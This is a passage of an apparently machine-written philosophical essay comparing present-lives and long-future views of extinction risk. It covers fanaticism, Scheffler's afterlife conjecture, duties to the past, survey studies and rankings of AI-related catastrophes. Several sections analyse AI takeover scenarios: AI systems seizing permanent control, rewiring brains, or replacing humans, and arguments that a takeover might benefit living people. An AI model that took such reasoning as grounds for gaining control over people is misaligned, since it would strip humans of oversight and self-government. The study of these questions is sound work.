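This exceeds 10,000 only if *r* is below 0.000000012, or about one such event every 80 million years. If people begin to settle other stars in a thousand years, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of lives at stake keeps growing, so one event every 7,400 years is rare enough. On more optimistic assumptions, where the gift lowers the risk by one in ten billion and the solar system eventually supports a hundred times as much well-being as the Earth does now, preventing extinction is better even with one event every 170 years.

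Tarsney then allows for uncertainty by assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of space settlement and, if settlement happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events are as rare as one in a million years. On these assumptions, preventing extinction is worth at least 47 times as much as the health spending. Tarsney concludes that the argument for longtermism probably still holds, but that the future worth planning for may be thousands or millions of years long, rather than billions. The result also depends heavily on very unlikely possibilities.

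### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Suppose someone can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the certain option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die. Philosophers call the willingness to take such gambles, however small the chance, *fanaticism* if the only condition is that the possible gain is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail.

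Refusing every such gamble also has a drawback. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of choices that starts with a certainty of saving a thousand people. Each step lowers the chance of success by 1% of its current value but multiplies the number of people saved by ten. Each step looks like a good exchange, yet after about 2,750 of them the chance is one in a trillion. Anyone who refuses the final gamble must refuse some step along the way. If they would refuse it however many people it could save, then at some step they would turn down any number of extra lives to avoid a tiny fall in the chance of success.

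The chances involved in AI safety need not be so small. People wear seat belts even though driving 500 miles carries only about a one-in-a-million risk of death. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, so a government that spent it would hardly be fanatical. If the effect is proportional, a donor who gives $10,000 has only a one-in-ten-billion chance. The objection is therefore stronger against individual donations than against public spending.

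### What each objection leaves of the future's value

The table below applies several of these assumptions to Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point. Where the calculation depends on the length of the future, it assumes ten billion lives per century.

| Assumption | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ future lives | 10 quadrillion |
| 10¹⁶ future lives | 100 million |
| 10¹⁴ future lives | 1 million |
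| 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century, otherwise 20% for ever | 1 million |
| Risk stays at 20% per century for ever | 500 |
| The value of a life falls by 1% for each year until it is lived | 100 |
| Only people alive today count | 80 |

If the risk of extinction stays high, the expected size of the future is no longer astronomical, but preventing extinction is still about six times as valuable as on the present-lives view. With a 1% yearly reduction in value, preventing extinction is worth almost the same on both views. Only the person-affecting objection gives future lives no weight regardless of how long humanity might last and how much anyone can do about it.

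Objections to relying on tiny chances apply to present and future lives alike. Someone who ignores every chance below one in a million must ignore this reduction completely, including the 80 people alive today whom it saves in expectation. The same person could still care about the distant future when a government has a one-in-a-thousand chance of protecting it. Someone can also value future lives but doubt that anyone can predict the effects of their actions. If nobody can tell which actions help, that value can't guide decisions.

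Someone who thinks that uncreated people lose nothing can still want humanity to survive, for reasons that do not involve adding up lives.

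## Caring about descendants and about humanity's survival

Everyone now alive will die whether or not humanity survives. The key difference, as Mogensen suggests in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, seems to be whether other people outlive them. One possible reason this matters so much is that more people then get to live good lives. But people also love their children, work on projects that will outlast them, and belong to traditions they would hate to see end. They can care about the future for any of these reasons without estimating how many lives it holds.

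Two test cases show how these reasons differ from a count of lives. In the first, humanity lasts either another ten generations (300 years, at thirty years per generation) or another ten thousand (300,000 years). If the population stays the same size and equally happy throughout, the longer future is a thousand times as good according to total utilitarianism. In the second, humanity ends painlessly because everyone freely decides to have no children, and the last people live long, comfortable lives. A total utilitarian would consider this an immense loss, while someone with a strict person-affecting view would see no loss at all.

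### Children and grandchildren

The present-lives view already includes a parent's worry about what AI could do to a five-year-old daughter. The daughter is alive now and would be 79 in 2100, so most of this century's danger falls within her likely lifetime. But a childless 25-year-old may care about grandchildren who will not be born until 2080, and a strict presentist gives those grandchildren no weight.

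Most people think caring about their own family is a duty as well as a feeling. A father who gave his daughter's food money to an excellent charity would be failing her, however many strangers he saved. Evolution may explain why parents feel this way, but Scheffler (2012) points out in *The Afterlife* that this does not show that parental love is not really love. Scheffler also thinks that people without children can have much the same tie to the future. If friends, a community or a nation will outlive them, the future seems less like a gathering of strangers and more like "a party one had to leave early".

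Love for descendants probably fades over the generations. Suppose someone cares half as much about each generation as about the one before, starting with a weight of 1/2 for their children. The total weight of all later generations is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

and the first ten generations supply 99.9% of it. Ten thousand generations then matter hardly more than ten. If concern fell by only 1% per generation, ten thousand would matter about ten times as much as ten, which is still far short of a thousand.

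Concern can also pass down the generations. A woman who loves her grandson wants the people he loves to do well, and he will love his own grandchildren. This gives her some reason to care about people she will never meet, but the concern still weakens with each generation unless she cares about his grandchildren as much as he does.

Love for one's descendants gives little reason to object to humanity ending because people choose to stop having children. Such love is mainly a wish that whatever descendants one has will do well. If everyone, including one's own children, is content not to have any more, nobody one loves is worse off. A couple who remain childless do not wrong their parents, though some parents would be sad to have no grandchildren.

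### A world without children

Scheffler argues that people's concern for the future goes well beyond the particular people they love. In the lectures on which the book *Death and the Afterlife* is based, he uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death.

Suppose a woman knows that she will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after she dies. Scheffler expects that she would care a great deal about the disaster, though she would never experience it. She would probably not weigh up whether it was good or bad overall, even though it would end torture and genocide along with love and joy. She might also lose interest in much of what she does. If she is a cancer researcher, a cure may be decades away, and most of its value lies in helping many people over a long time. Her own death does not make the work pointless, because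 others can finish it and benefit from it, but they could not do so if everyone were about to die.

Part of her distress would be about friends and family dying early. To set that aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which no birth has been recorded for more than 25 years. The infertility does not shorten anybody's life, but suicide increases and most people sink into apathy, losing interest even in sex. Scheffler does not need every detail to be right, because his *afterlife conjecture* is only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities.

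If the conjecture is true, people are less selfish than they seem. Everyone alive today will be dead in little more than a century, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. In the infertile world, the same people die at the same ages, and the only difference is that nobody replaces them. Someone who accepts ordinary mortality but finds this catastrophic cares more, in some ways, about whether unknown people will be born than about their own survival.

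A more selfish explanation is that the youngest people in the infertile world would grow old with nobody to produce their food or nurse them. Scheffler replies by imagining that robots will look after them. Even then, he thinks, most people would find the end of humanity far more disturbing than their own deaths. Another explanation is that people in the novel are reacting to a shock, since they grew up expecting humanity to continue. Scheffler doubts that growing up knowing humanity would end would help, because the last generation might never gain the confidence that their elders had lost.

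Scheffler admits that all of this is speculation about how people would react. It is most convincing for projects such as cancer research, and less so for enjoying a novel or a good meal. He says that some things would still matter, such as relief from severe pain and probably friendship. Parfit's question involves billions of deaths, which can easily hide a concern for humanity's survival that the infertile world isolates, so most people's answer to it may not count against the conjecture.

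People in the infertile world might also be mistaken to despair. Scheffler imagines a drug that would make everyone there believe, falsely, that humanity will continue. Most people would think this a much worse remedy than restoring fertility, which suggests they believe the value of their activities depends on humanity actually having a future. It is harder to say whether they are right. A cure for cancer would plainly be worth less if humanity were about to end, but Scheffler is less certain that the same is true of a historian's research on the Bulgarian army.

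### How long humanity would have to last

The argument from present projects gives much stronger support for wanting humanity to survive a few more centuries than for wanting it to survive hundreds of thousands of years. A cancer researcher who learned that humanity would die out in 300 years would still have an excellent reason to go to work. Scheffler discusses a scene in the film *Annie Hall* in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. If it were due shortly after Alvy's death, his refusal might be reasonable. Scheffler concludes that people need humanity to last for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after they die, but not for ever, and suspects that they do not know how to think about billions of years.

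A defender of the argument can reply that the tenth generation will need successors too. If lives near the end go badly, anyone who cares about the tenth generation has a reason to want an eleventh, and so on. But unless humanity is immortal, some generation must be the last, and a later end only moves the loss to a later generation. The philosopher James Lenman argues in *On Becoming Extinct*, which Scheffler cites, that since humanity will die out some day, it makes no difference from an impersonal standpoint whether this happens sooner or later, although each generation has reasons of its own to prefer later. A longer future does contain more generations that live well before the last one, but counting that as a gain means going back to adding up lives.

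In *Why worry about future generations?* (2018), Scheffler gives four reasons for wanting the chain of generations to continue indefinitely. *Reasons of interest* arise because our own projects depend on later people, and *reasons of reciprocity* because later people also depend on us. *Reasons of love* come from love of humanity itself, and *reasons of valuation* from valuing other things that would disappear with it, such as singing, jokes and friendship. The first two probably weaken after a few centuries, because they depend on what the future does for people now, but the other two need not. Someone who loves music can want people to be singing in 300,000 years, though this hardly makes a future of that length a thousand times as good as one of 300 years.

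Greaves, in a review of the book, doubts that the four reasons are a real alternative to the utilitarian one. If reasons of interest are selfish, Greaves argues, it would be "somewhat grotesque" to give much weight to whether one's life feels worthwhile while hanging out the laundry when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects the selfish reading and says that people have an interest in humanity's survival partly because future generations already matter to them. Greaves replies that reasons of interest would then add nothing to the other reasons for caring. Greaves also objects that saying people love humanity describes their concern but doesn't show that they ought to have it.

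This objection seems right about people who do not already care, since Scheffler gives them little reason to start. It matters less for people who already care, since a man can have a reason to protect his friend without first having a theory of why she is valuable.

Unlike the characters in James's novel, people might choose to be the last generation. If they were content with their lives, reasons of interest would lose most of their force. The singing and the jokes would still disappear, so reasons of love and valuation would remain. These are reasons to regret the choice, but they do not show that it would wrong anybody.

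Scheffler also asks whether it would be enough if a new species of nonhuman persons appeared as humanity died out. That might be some consolation, depending on what the species was like and how its history was connected to ours, but Scheffler doubts it would seem as good as human survival. The 2018 book ties people's concern to a chain of generations with familiar causal links between them. Crocker (2021) thinks people would and should care even if the links were very unfamiliar. A civilization of machines that humans had built might be linked to us in this way, if the machines were persons at all.

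### Humanity as something worth preserving

Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) compares two moral reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximize the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to such a thing is to sustain it.

Someone can want humanity to continue without wanting the largest possible population. Similarly, someone who values Welsh for its own sake will try to keep it alive, but has no reason to invent as many new languages as possible.

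It is less clear what has to continue. Frick imagines a world in which each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next one is born. The species survives, but family life, history and cultural traditions do not, and much of what people value about humanity is lost with them. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes that most people use the word to mean more than all living humans, and that many writers build reasons for valuing humanity into its definition. This can make the argument too easy, because if "humanity" means human life together with everything precious about it, it is worth preserving by definition.

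Final value does not increase in proportion to how long humanity lasts. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard suggest that one human being who lived for two billion years might add less final value than six billion people living together over the next five thousand years. So Frick's reason favours ten thousand generations over ten, but it doesn't determine by how much.

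If humanity is valuable in itself, that is a reason against ending it, even voluntarily. A unanimous decision to have no children would destroy that value as completely as an asteroid would. Consent makes no difference to this, just as the trustees of a museum would still be destroying something precious if they all agreed to burn its paintings. But other reasons could outweigh the loss. Few people would force anyone to have children to save a language, and it is far from obvious that the value of humanity would justify it either.

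### If an act is wrong only when it wrongs someone

Many people think that an act cannot be wrong unless it wrongs somebody. *Contractualism*, one theory of this kind, holds roughly that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject, on their own behalf, any rule that allowed it. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns applies the theory to four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, mean the loss of rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two.

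This excludes Frick's reason, because humanity is not a person who can object to a rule, but it leaves room for part of Scheffler's. If the last generation would live in despair, as in James's novel, its members have a complaint against anyone who brought that about. An AI system's developers would wrong eight billion people by recklessly causing their deaths. But if everyone chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, these objections would not apply. It also would not matter, for its own sake, whether humanity would otherwise have lasted ten more generations or ten thousand.

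In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) argue that nothing inherent in contractualism prevents it from giving weight to the interests of people who might never exist. If they are right, Finneron-Burns needs a further argument for leaving those interests out.

### What people owe to the dead

The same two philosophers give another answer in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019). They argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong the earlier people who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity. This argument does not rely on complaints from possible people.

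Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a liver transplant. Michael, a stranger, gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting what Michael gave up. Kaczmarek and Beard think that people now alive are in a similar position. They have benefited from the sacrifices of earlier generations, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

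Finneron-Burns objects that nobody can betray a trust they never agreed to. If she gives her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will pay for their children's college, they do not betray her by buying a new kitchen. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours do betray her trust, but may be justified in doing so, since giving up the kitchen could be too much to ask.

Her other objection, in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), is that the argument assumes people benefit from coming into existence, which many person-affecting theorists deny. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that a good life can be good *for* someone without being *better* for them than never existing. They point to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm. Because of the non-identity problem, many people alive today cannot say that Petrov made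 them better off. They are still grateful to him, and their gratitude does not seem misplaced.

On this account a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile, so ten thousand further generations are better than ten. But the complaint belongs to the person who made the sacrifice. A soldier who died at twenty for posterity lost perhaps fifty years of life, and he was probably thinking of his children's generation. It is hard to see how his complaint could become a thousand times stronger because the future he made possible was a thousand times longer.

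The duty also has limits. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that it determines what someone should do only if it broadly fits that person's long-term interests and idea of a good life. So the soldier's great-granddaughter may owe it to him to support affordable precautions against extinction, but she hardly owes it to him to have a child she does not want.

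## Which outcomes each view ranks as worst

Killing everyone would be terrible on both the present-lives view and the long-future view, but the two views differ on which other outcomes come close. The table below ranks six outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6. The present-lives column compares each one with life going on much as it does now. The long-future column assumes that humanity would otherwise have had at least a billion good years and could have settled other stars.

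| Outcome | Present-lives view | Long-future view |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies at once | 1 (tied): 8 billion deaths | 1: the whole future |
| 99% die and the survivors rebuild | 3: 7.92 billion deaths | 6: about 0.001% of the future |
| AI takes control but people live on in comfort | Anywhere from 4 to 6: no deaths, but a loss of freedom | 3: nearly everything beyond Earth |
| Humanity ends slowly through childlessness | 4: no early deaths, but a hard old age for the last people | 2: almost the whole future |
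| Humans die and other minds replace them | 1 (tied): 8 billion deaths | 4: half the future, if there is an even chance that the minds' lives are as good as ours |
| Advanced AI is never built | 5: nobody dies sooner, but ageing still kills everyone | 5: unknown |

Ranks 4 and 5 in the last column are rough judgements, because nobody knows how good the lives of machine minds would be or how well humanity would do without advanced AI.

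### The gap between 99% and 100%

If a catastrophe killed 99% of people, as in Parfit's example, 7.92 billion would die. Killing everyone would add 80 million deaths, so on the present-lives view extinction is only about 1% worse. The difference may be even smaller, because the survivors would have less to lose than people do today. They would have lost almost everyone they knew and might go hungry for the rest of their lives.

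On the long-future view, nearly all of the loss lies in that gap. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives works out at ten million new lives a year. Suppose the survivors take 10,000 years to rebuild, and the population in the meantime is so small that we can ignore it. The world then misses

10,000 × 10 million = 10¹¹ lives,

or 0.001% of the total. Extinction loses the other 99.999% as well.

This ranking depends on the survivors recovering. If there is a 10% chance that they never do, near-extinction means losing a tenth of the future in expectation, and ranks far closer to extinction. Greaves counts a war or pandemic as an existential catastrophe if it leaves a small population living at subsistence level and advanced civilization never returns. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns thinks that anyone who objects to extinction would probably be just as troubled by a catastrophe that leaves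 very few people alive.

Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a catastrophe is not existential if humanity ever recovers from it, even after many millennia. A recovery that slow would not help people alive today.

Unlike survivors of a nuclear war, people who survived an AI takeover that killed 99% of humanity would have to live under the AI system, which would have a strong reason to stop them from rebuilding anything that could threaten it. The second row of the table therefore fits other AI disasters better, such as a pandemic that terrorists design with an AI system's help. It could also fit a failed takeover, which Greenblatt mentions in notes for Redwood Research as another way that many people could die.

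### A takeover that spares people

The two views disagree most sharply about a takeover that kills nobody. Suppose AI systems gain permanent control of the world and provide everyone with food, housing and good medical care. This would still be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, because humanity would lose its long-term potential. In Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from *The Precipice*, Ord observes that humanity, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, can choose its own future. People would lose that ability after a takeover.

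The long-future view ranks this outcome so badly because of what people might otherwise have had. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, humanity could have 10¹⁴ more lives on Earth or 10³⁶ across the Milky Way. If the AI systems left people the Earth and kept everything else, humanity would get one life for every 10²² it could have had. Yet 10¹⁴ is about a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived, and few people would call a million years of peace and plenty a catastrophe.

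Someone who doubts that people would ever have left the Earth should rank humanity's confinement to it as much less bad. One definition Greaves considers counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves suggests that "large" could mean 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. Confinement to the Earth easily meets either threshold if settling the galaxy was a real possibility, but it might meet neither otherwise.

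People alive today could gain from an AI takeover if they survived it. Someone with forty years left might live for centuries if the AI systems shared a cure for ageing. Bostrom argues that if only existing people count and superintelligence could greatly lengthen their lives, the highest tolerable chance that it is misaligned is "plausibly as high as 100%", because people might well survive a misaligned superintelligence.

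People who survive may not live comfortably. Greenblatt points out that an AI system that cared only slightly about people might boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter, because that would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs might take even fewer.

The two views also differ on how much the length of a takeover matters. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent. Only the rulers know this, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow them. Greaves leans towards saying that the existential catastrophe happens when the dictators take power, and that people who later learn the dictatorship is permanent are only discovering the catastrophe. On the present-lives view, a dictatorship that falls after 150 years is as bad as one that lasts forever, since everyone alive today will be dead by then. But if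 people learned that it was permanent, they would lose hope, which would be a further harm.

### Why losing control could still harm living people

Someone who holds the present-lives view can reply that freedom matters to living people too. Ord mentions Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots are ordered to serve people and guard them from harm. The robots keep everyone safe by stopping people from doing anything that might be dangerous, which leaves them with nothing to do, and they operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy.

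Some changes of this kind would be as bad as dying, so Greenblatt's estimate of deaths includes people whose brains an AI system rewires, without their informed consent, to approve of it.

Even under a gentler takeover, people could not vote the AI systems out or move to a country outside their control, and their comfort would last only as long as the systems chose to provide it. Whether this makes their lives worse depends on what makes a life go well. Someone who never notices the change has lost nothing if only pleasant experiences matter. But if it also matters whether people run their own lives, that person is worse off, even without ever trying to do anything the AI systems would forbid.

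Eight billion people with an average of forty years left have 320 billion years of life between them. If losing control of AI made each of those years a fifth less valuable, the loss would equal 64 billion years of life, as much as killing 1.6 billion people.

But if the AI systems also doubled everyone's remaining time to 80 years, each person would have the equivalent of 64 good years (80 × 0.8) instead of 40. Many people also have little control to lose. A farmer under a dictatorship, for example, has no say in how the country is run and might gladly accept a change of rulers in exchange for a reliable doctor.

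On the present-lives view, an AI takeover that left people comfortable could be a grave harm, but it is hard to see how it could be as bad as extinction. Even if it halved the value of everyone's remaining years and did nothing to lengthen their lives, the harm would equal four billion deaths. On the long-future view, being confined to the Earth for ever is almost exactly as bad as extinction if humanity could otherwise have filled the galaxy.

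### Childlessness and replacement

Advanced AI could end humanity without killing anybody, for instance if people came to prefer artificial companions to families. If births stopped today, the last person would die in about 120 years. That is roughly one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, so the long-future view ranks this outcome as almost as bad as everyone dying tomorrow. The present-lives view ranks everyone dying tomorrow as far worse, because it would mean eight billion early deaths, while an end to births would cause none. The last people would suffer if nobody could look after them in old age, but machines might do that.

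Researchers also disagree about whether to call this extinction. Greenblatt does not count it if people make an informed choice to die out. The best extinction-based definition Greaves finds, the premature end of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", makes no exception for consent. A slow decline is less dangerous than a sudden disaster in one respect, because people have decades to change their minds, but the table covers only the case in which they never do.

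If machines kill everyone and then build their own civilization, that civilization does not change how bad the outcome is on the present-lives view. On the long-future view, how much is lost depends on what the machines are like. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord's remark that if people create new kinds of moral agents, by which he means beings that can respond to moral reasons, the word "humanity" in the definition of existential catastrophe should include them.

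Greaves uses a different test, under which replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the new beings are intelligent and *sentient* (able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain). A machine that reasons well about right and wrong but feels nothing could pass one test and fail the other. Greaves adds that even replacement by unfeeling AI systems might not be a catastrophe if they went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

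Some people would welcome such successors. *Levels of Doom* describes "successionists", who hope for superintelligence for its own sake and may regard some risk of human extinction as acceptable. A successionist and a parent worried about her children could agree completely on what AI will do, yet the successionist could rank this outcome among the best and the parent could rank it among the worst.

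Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine feels anything. If people guessed wrong and their machine successors had no experiences, the outcome would be as bad on the long-future view as everyone dying. The even chance in the table only illustrates this uncertainty.

### Why never building advanced AI is not safe either

Never building advanced AI removes the danger of a takeover, but ageing and disease will still kill the people alive today within about a century. In Bostrom's words, "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". This is no worse than what people already expect, so it ranks low on the present-lives list of worst outcomes. It looks much worse compared with a well-behaved superintelligence that cured ageing, because people would lose far more years than they now have left.

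Humanity's future would also be at risk without AI. Shulman and Thornley report Ord's estimates that the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century is about 0.1% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics. If those risks stayed the same every century, humanity would have only about a 4% chance of surviving another 10,000 years. A well-behaved superintelligence might help reduce them. People might also manage this without it, and the table's fairly low rank for "never built" assumes that they probably would.

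Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. In that outcome, humanity survives but never reaches the level of technology it could have reached. If people cannot settle other stars without advanced AI, giving it up for ever could mean losing most of humanity's future.

If what matters is humanity's future, delaying AI by a thousand years could be well worth it if the delay made AI safer, since it would use up only a millionth of a billion-year future. For people alive today, such a delay would be the same as never getting AI, because none of them would live to see it.

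### What a probability of "catastrophe" measures

The same beliefs about AI can produce very different risk estimates, depending on which outcome is measured. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% and thinks that any takeover would ruin humanity's long-run future. She also accepts Greenblatt's guesses that a takeover would kill half of all people on average and would have a 25% chance of killing everyone. Her estimate of the risk from a takeover is then 10% for existential catastrophe, 2.5% for extinction, and 5% for the death of a typical person alive at the time.

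The differences can be larger for other dangers. Shulman and Thornley compare Ord's estimate of about 5% for a full-scale nuclear war with his 0.1% for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the same hundred years. The first is fifty times the second because Ord expects humanity to recover from most such wars. They also cite a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes. The median estimates were a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100 and a 2% chance that one would cause human extinction.

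The estimated chance of extinction can also be higher than that of existential catastrophe. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will kill everyone, but certain that the machines would then build a flourishing civilization, could put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI near zero.

Even careful researchers sometimes combine estimates of different things. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and put the risk of one at 17% or more over the next century. More than half of that figure comes from Ord's 10% estimate for existential catastrophe from AI, which includes permanent dystopias that could occur without anyone dying.

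The mistake makes little difference to their estimate of a citizen's risk of death. They assume that a catastrophe would kill five people in nine, so the AI part of that risk is 5.6% over the century. If Ord's 10% refers entirely to takeovers, using Greenblatt's average of one in two instead gives 5%.

Bostrom suggests a more general reading of the probability of doom in his calculations, as the expected share of people killed rather than the chance that everyone dies. A 10% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as a certainty that 10% of people die, since both mean 800 million expected deaths. On the long-future view the two are very different, because the first carries a 10% chance of losing humanity's whole future, while humanity could probably recover from the second within a few generations.

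Other definitions group near-extinction with extinction. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) call an event "omnicidal" if it kills all or almost all humans. This grouping makes good sense on the present-lives view, where the two outcomes differ by 1%. On the long-future view, whether it makes sense also depends on how often the survivors recover.

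A forecaster can avoid some of this confusion by giving a separate probability for each outcome. *Levels of Doom* separates "eutopia", a truly good future, from disempowerment and extinction. If a forecaster gives these 70%, 20% and 10%, a reader who only wants to know whether AI will kill everyone can use the 10%. A reader who cares mainly about the long-run future can add the 20% for disempowerment and get 30%.

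## How ordinary people judge human extinction

Parfit only guessed how most people would compare near-extinction with extinction. Schubert and colleagues tested the guess on about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad. On average, they thought paying to reduce the risk was somewhat more important than paying for education, health care or social security. But these answers fit both the present-lives view and the long-future view.

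### Three outcomes and two differences

The main experiment separates the two views. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. Those who gave the expected ranking then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers describe people who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

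Each participant saw one of five versions, assigned at random. The last two columns give the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | What participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilization | 80% or 100% of people become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
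| Reminder | The control text, plus a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless everyone dies | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | The control outcomes, but if anyone survives, humanity goes on to a very long future without war, crime or depression | 77% | 67% |

Every difference from the control version is statistically significant except the one for sterilization in the United States. Students at Oxford University saw only the first and last versions, and 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the first and 77% in the last. Among 71 people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause, the figures were 86% and 95%.

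The researchers expected people to feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans, and less for people who cannot have children than for people who die. Each change roughly doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that sympathy for the victims strongly affects the usual answer. Reminding participants of the lost future had a similar effect, although it told them little they could not have worked out themselves, so many had apparently not thought about it before. When participants also read that the future would be very good, most agreed with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad.

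The zebra result also fits Frick's idea that humanity is valuable for its own sake. People who want to save zebras from extinction probably want zebras to keep existing, and aren't adding up the happiness of future zebras. Some participants may have felt the same way about humans.

### Other explanations for the answers

Participants said which difference was greater, but not by how much. In a world of eight billion people, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Suppose a participant thinks that losing humanity's future is as bad as another three billion deaths. The second difference is then equivalent to 4.6 billion deaths, so this person still chooses the first. Someone who counts this way would switch only if they thought the lost future was worse than 4.8 billion deaths. So the three-quarters of British participants who chose the first difference in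 the control version may include many who care a lot about the future.

Some people may have expected the future to be disappointing. In the survey of 183 Americans, the average person thought the future would be about as good as the present, and people who expected a better future thought extinction worse. Schubert mentions another preliminary study in which people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. He saw this explanation as good news, because it should be easier to change people's minds about a fact than about a deeply held moral conviction.

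Others may have doubted that humanity could recover after losing 80% of its people. The version with the very good future removes both doubts, so it can't show which mattered more. Participants may also have expected humanity to have little future whatever happened. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people's beliefs about the end of the world predicted whether they wanted to prevent global threats or ignore them.

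The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked in an informal critique whether describing a very good future was "leading the witness". The version with this description, unlike the control version, also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever. Schubert called this version a very strong manipulation and accepted that a weaker one might have persuaded fewer people.

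In the sterilization version, some participants who found extinction uniquely bad may have been thinking about people already alive, who would have nobody younger to look after them in old age.

The researchers also left out everyone who gave an unexpected ranking. They made up 17% of the British control group and 22% of the group that saw the reminder. If those people are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the shares fall to 19% and 39%, so the reminder still roughly doubles the share. Consistent with this, Syropoulos (2025) reports three later online studies, with more than 8,700 participants, in which brief exercises helped people extend their moral concern to future generations.

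### Whether more happy people make the world better

People could care about the future without thinking that every extra happy life makes the world better. In the preliminary survey, the average answer on that point was close to neutral. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked participants to imagine adding one person to a world of one million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference, participants rated adding an extremely happy person 5.1 on average and adding an extremely unhappy person 3.1.

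So on average, participants thought creating the happy person was about as good as creating the unhappy person was bad. This conflicts with strict person-affecting views. A second experiment gave similar results with an empty world and with one that already held ten billion people, although the effect was weaker in the populated world.

But people did not always prefer larger populations. In another experiment, participants compared happy civilizations that would last for millions of years, with several planets to live on and no overcrowding. They preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. The median participant thought the ideal population was 1.5 million. Under total utilitarianism, ten billion equally happy people are ten times as good as one billion. The argument from the size of the future depends on huge populations, but these participants stopped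 preferring larger populations once the numbers were huge. Several comments suggested that some participants may still have worried about crowding, even though the researchers had told them to ignore it.

People may care more about how long humanity lasts than about how many people live. In a conference poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues describe a choice between one million people at a time for 300,000 years and one billion at a time for 300 years. Both futures contain 300 billion years of life, and people are equally happy in both, so a total utilitarian would be indifferent. Participants preferred the longer future. Scheffler's reasons for wanting humanity to continue explain this preference better than a count of lives does.

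The evidence on happy lives is still thin. Reinstein summarizes two expert evaluations of the 2022 paper. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence in the finding about adding people, because the answer might change depending on which other populations were available to choose from. The second doubted that forced choices between populations reveal moral intuitions at all. In one experiment, fewer than half of participants noticed that two populations had the same total happiness.

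Other psychologists measure support for longtermism directly. According to Law, Syropoulos and Young (2023), about 25% of people strongly agree with its principles. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) note that these people are also more aware of extinction threats and more generous towards future generations. They may not all share Parfit's view of extinction, since someone might want to protect the people of 2300 from nuclear waste but think it no loss if nobody were alive then.

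### How high a priority people give it

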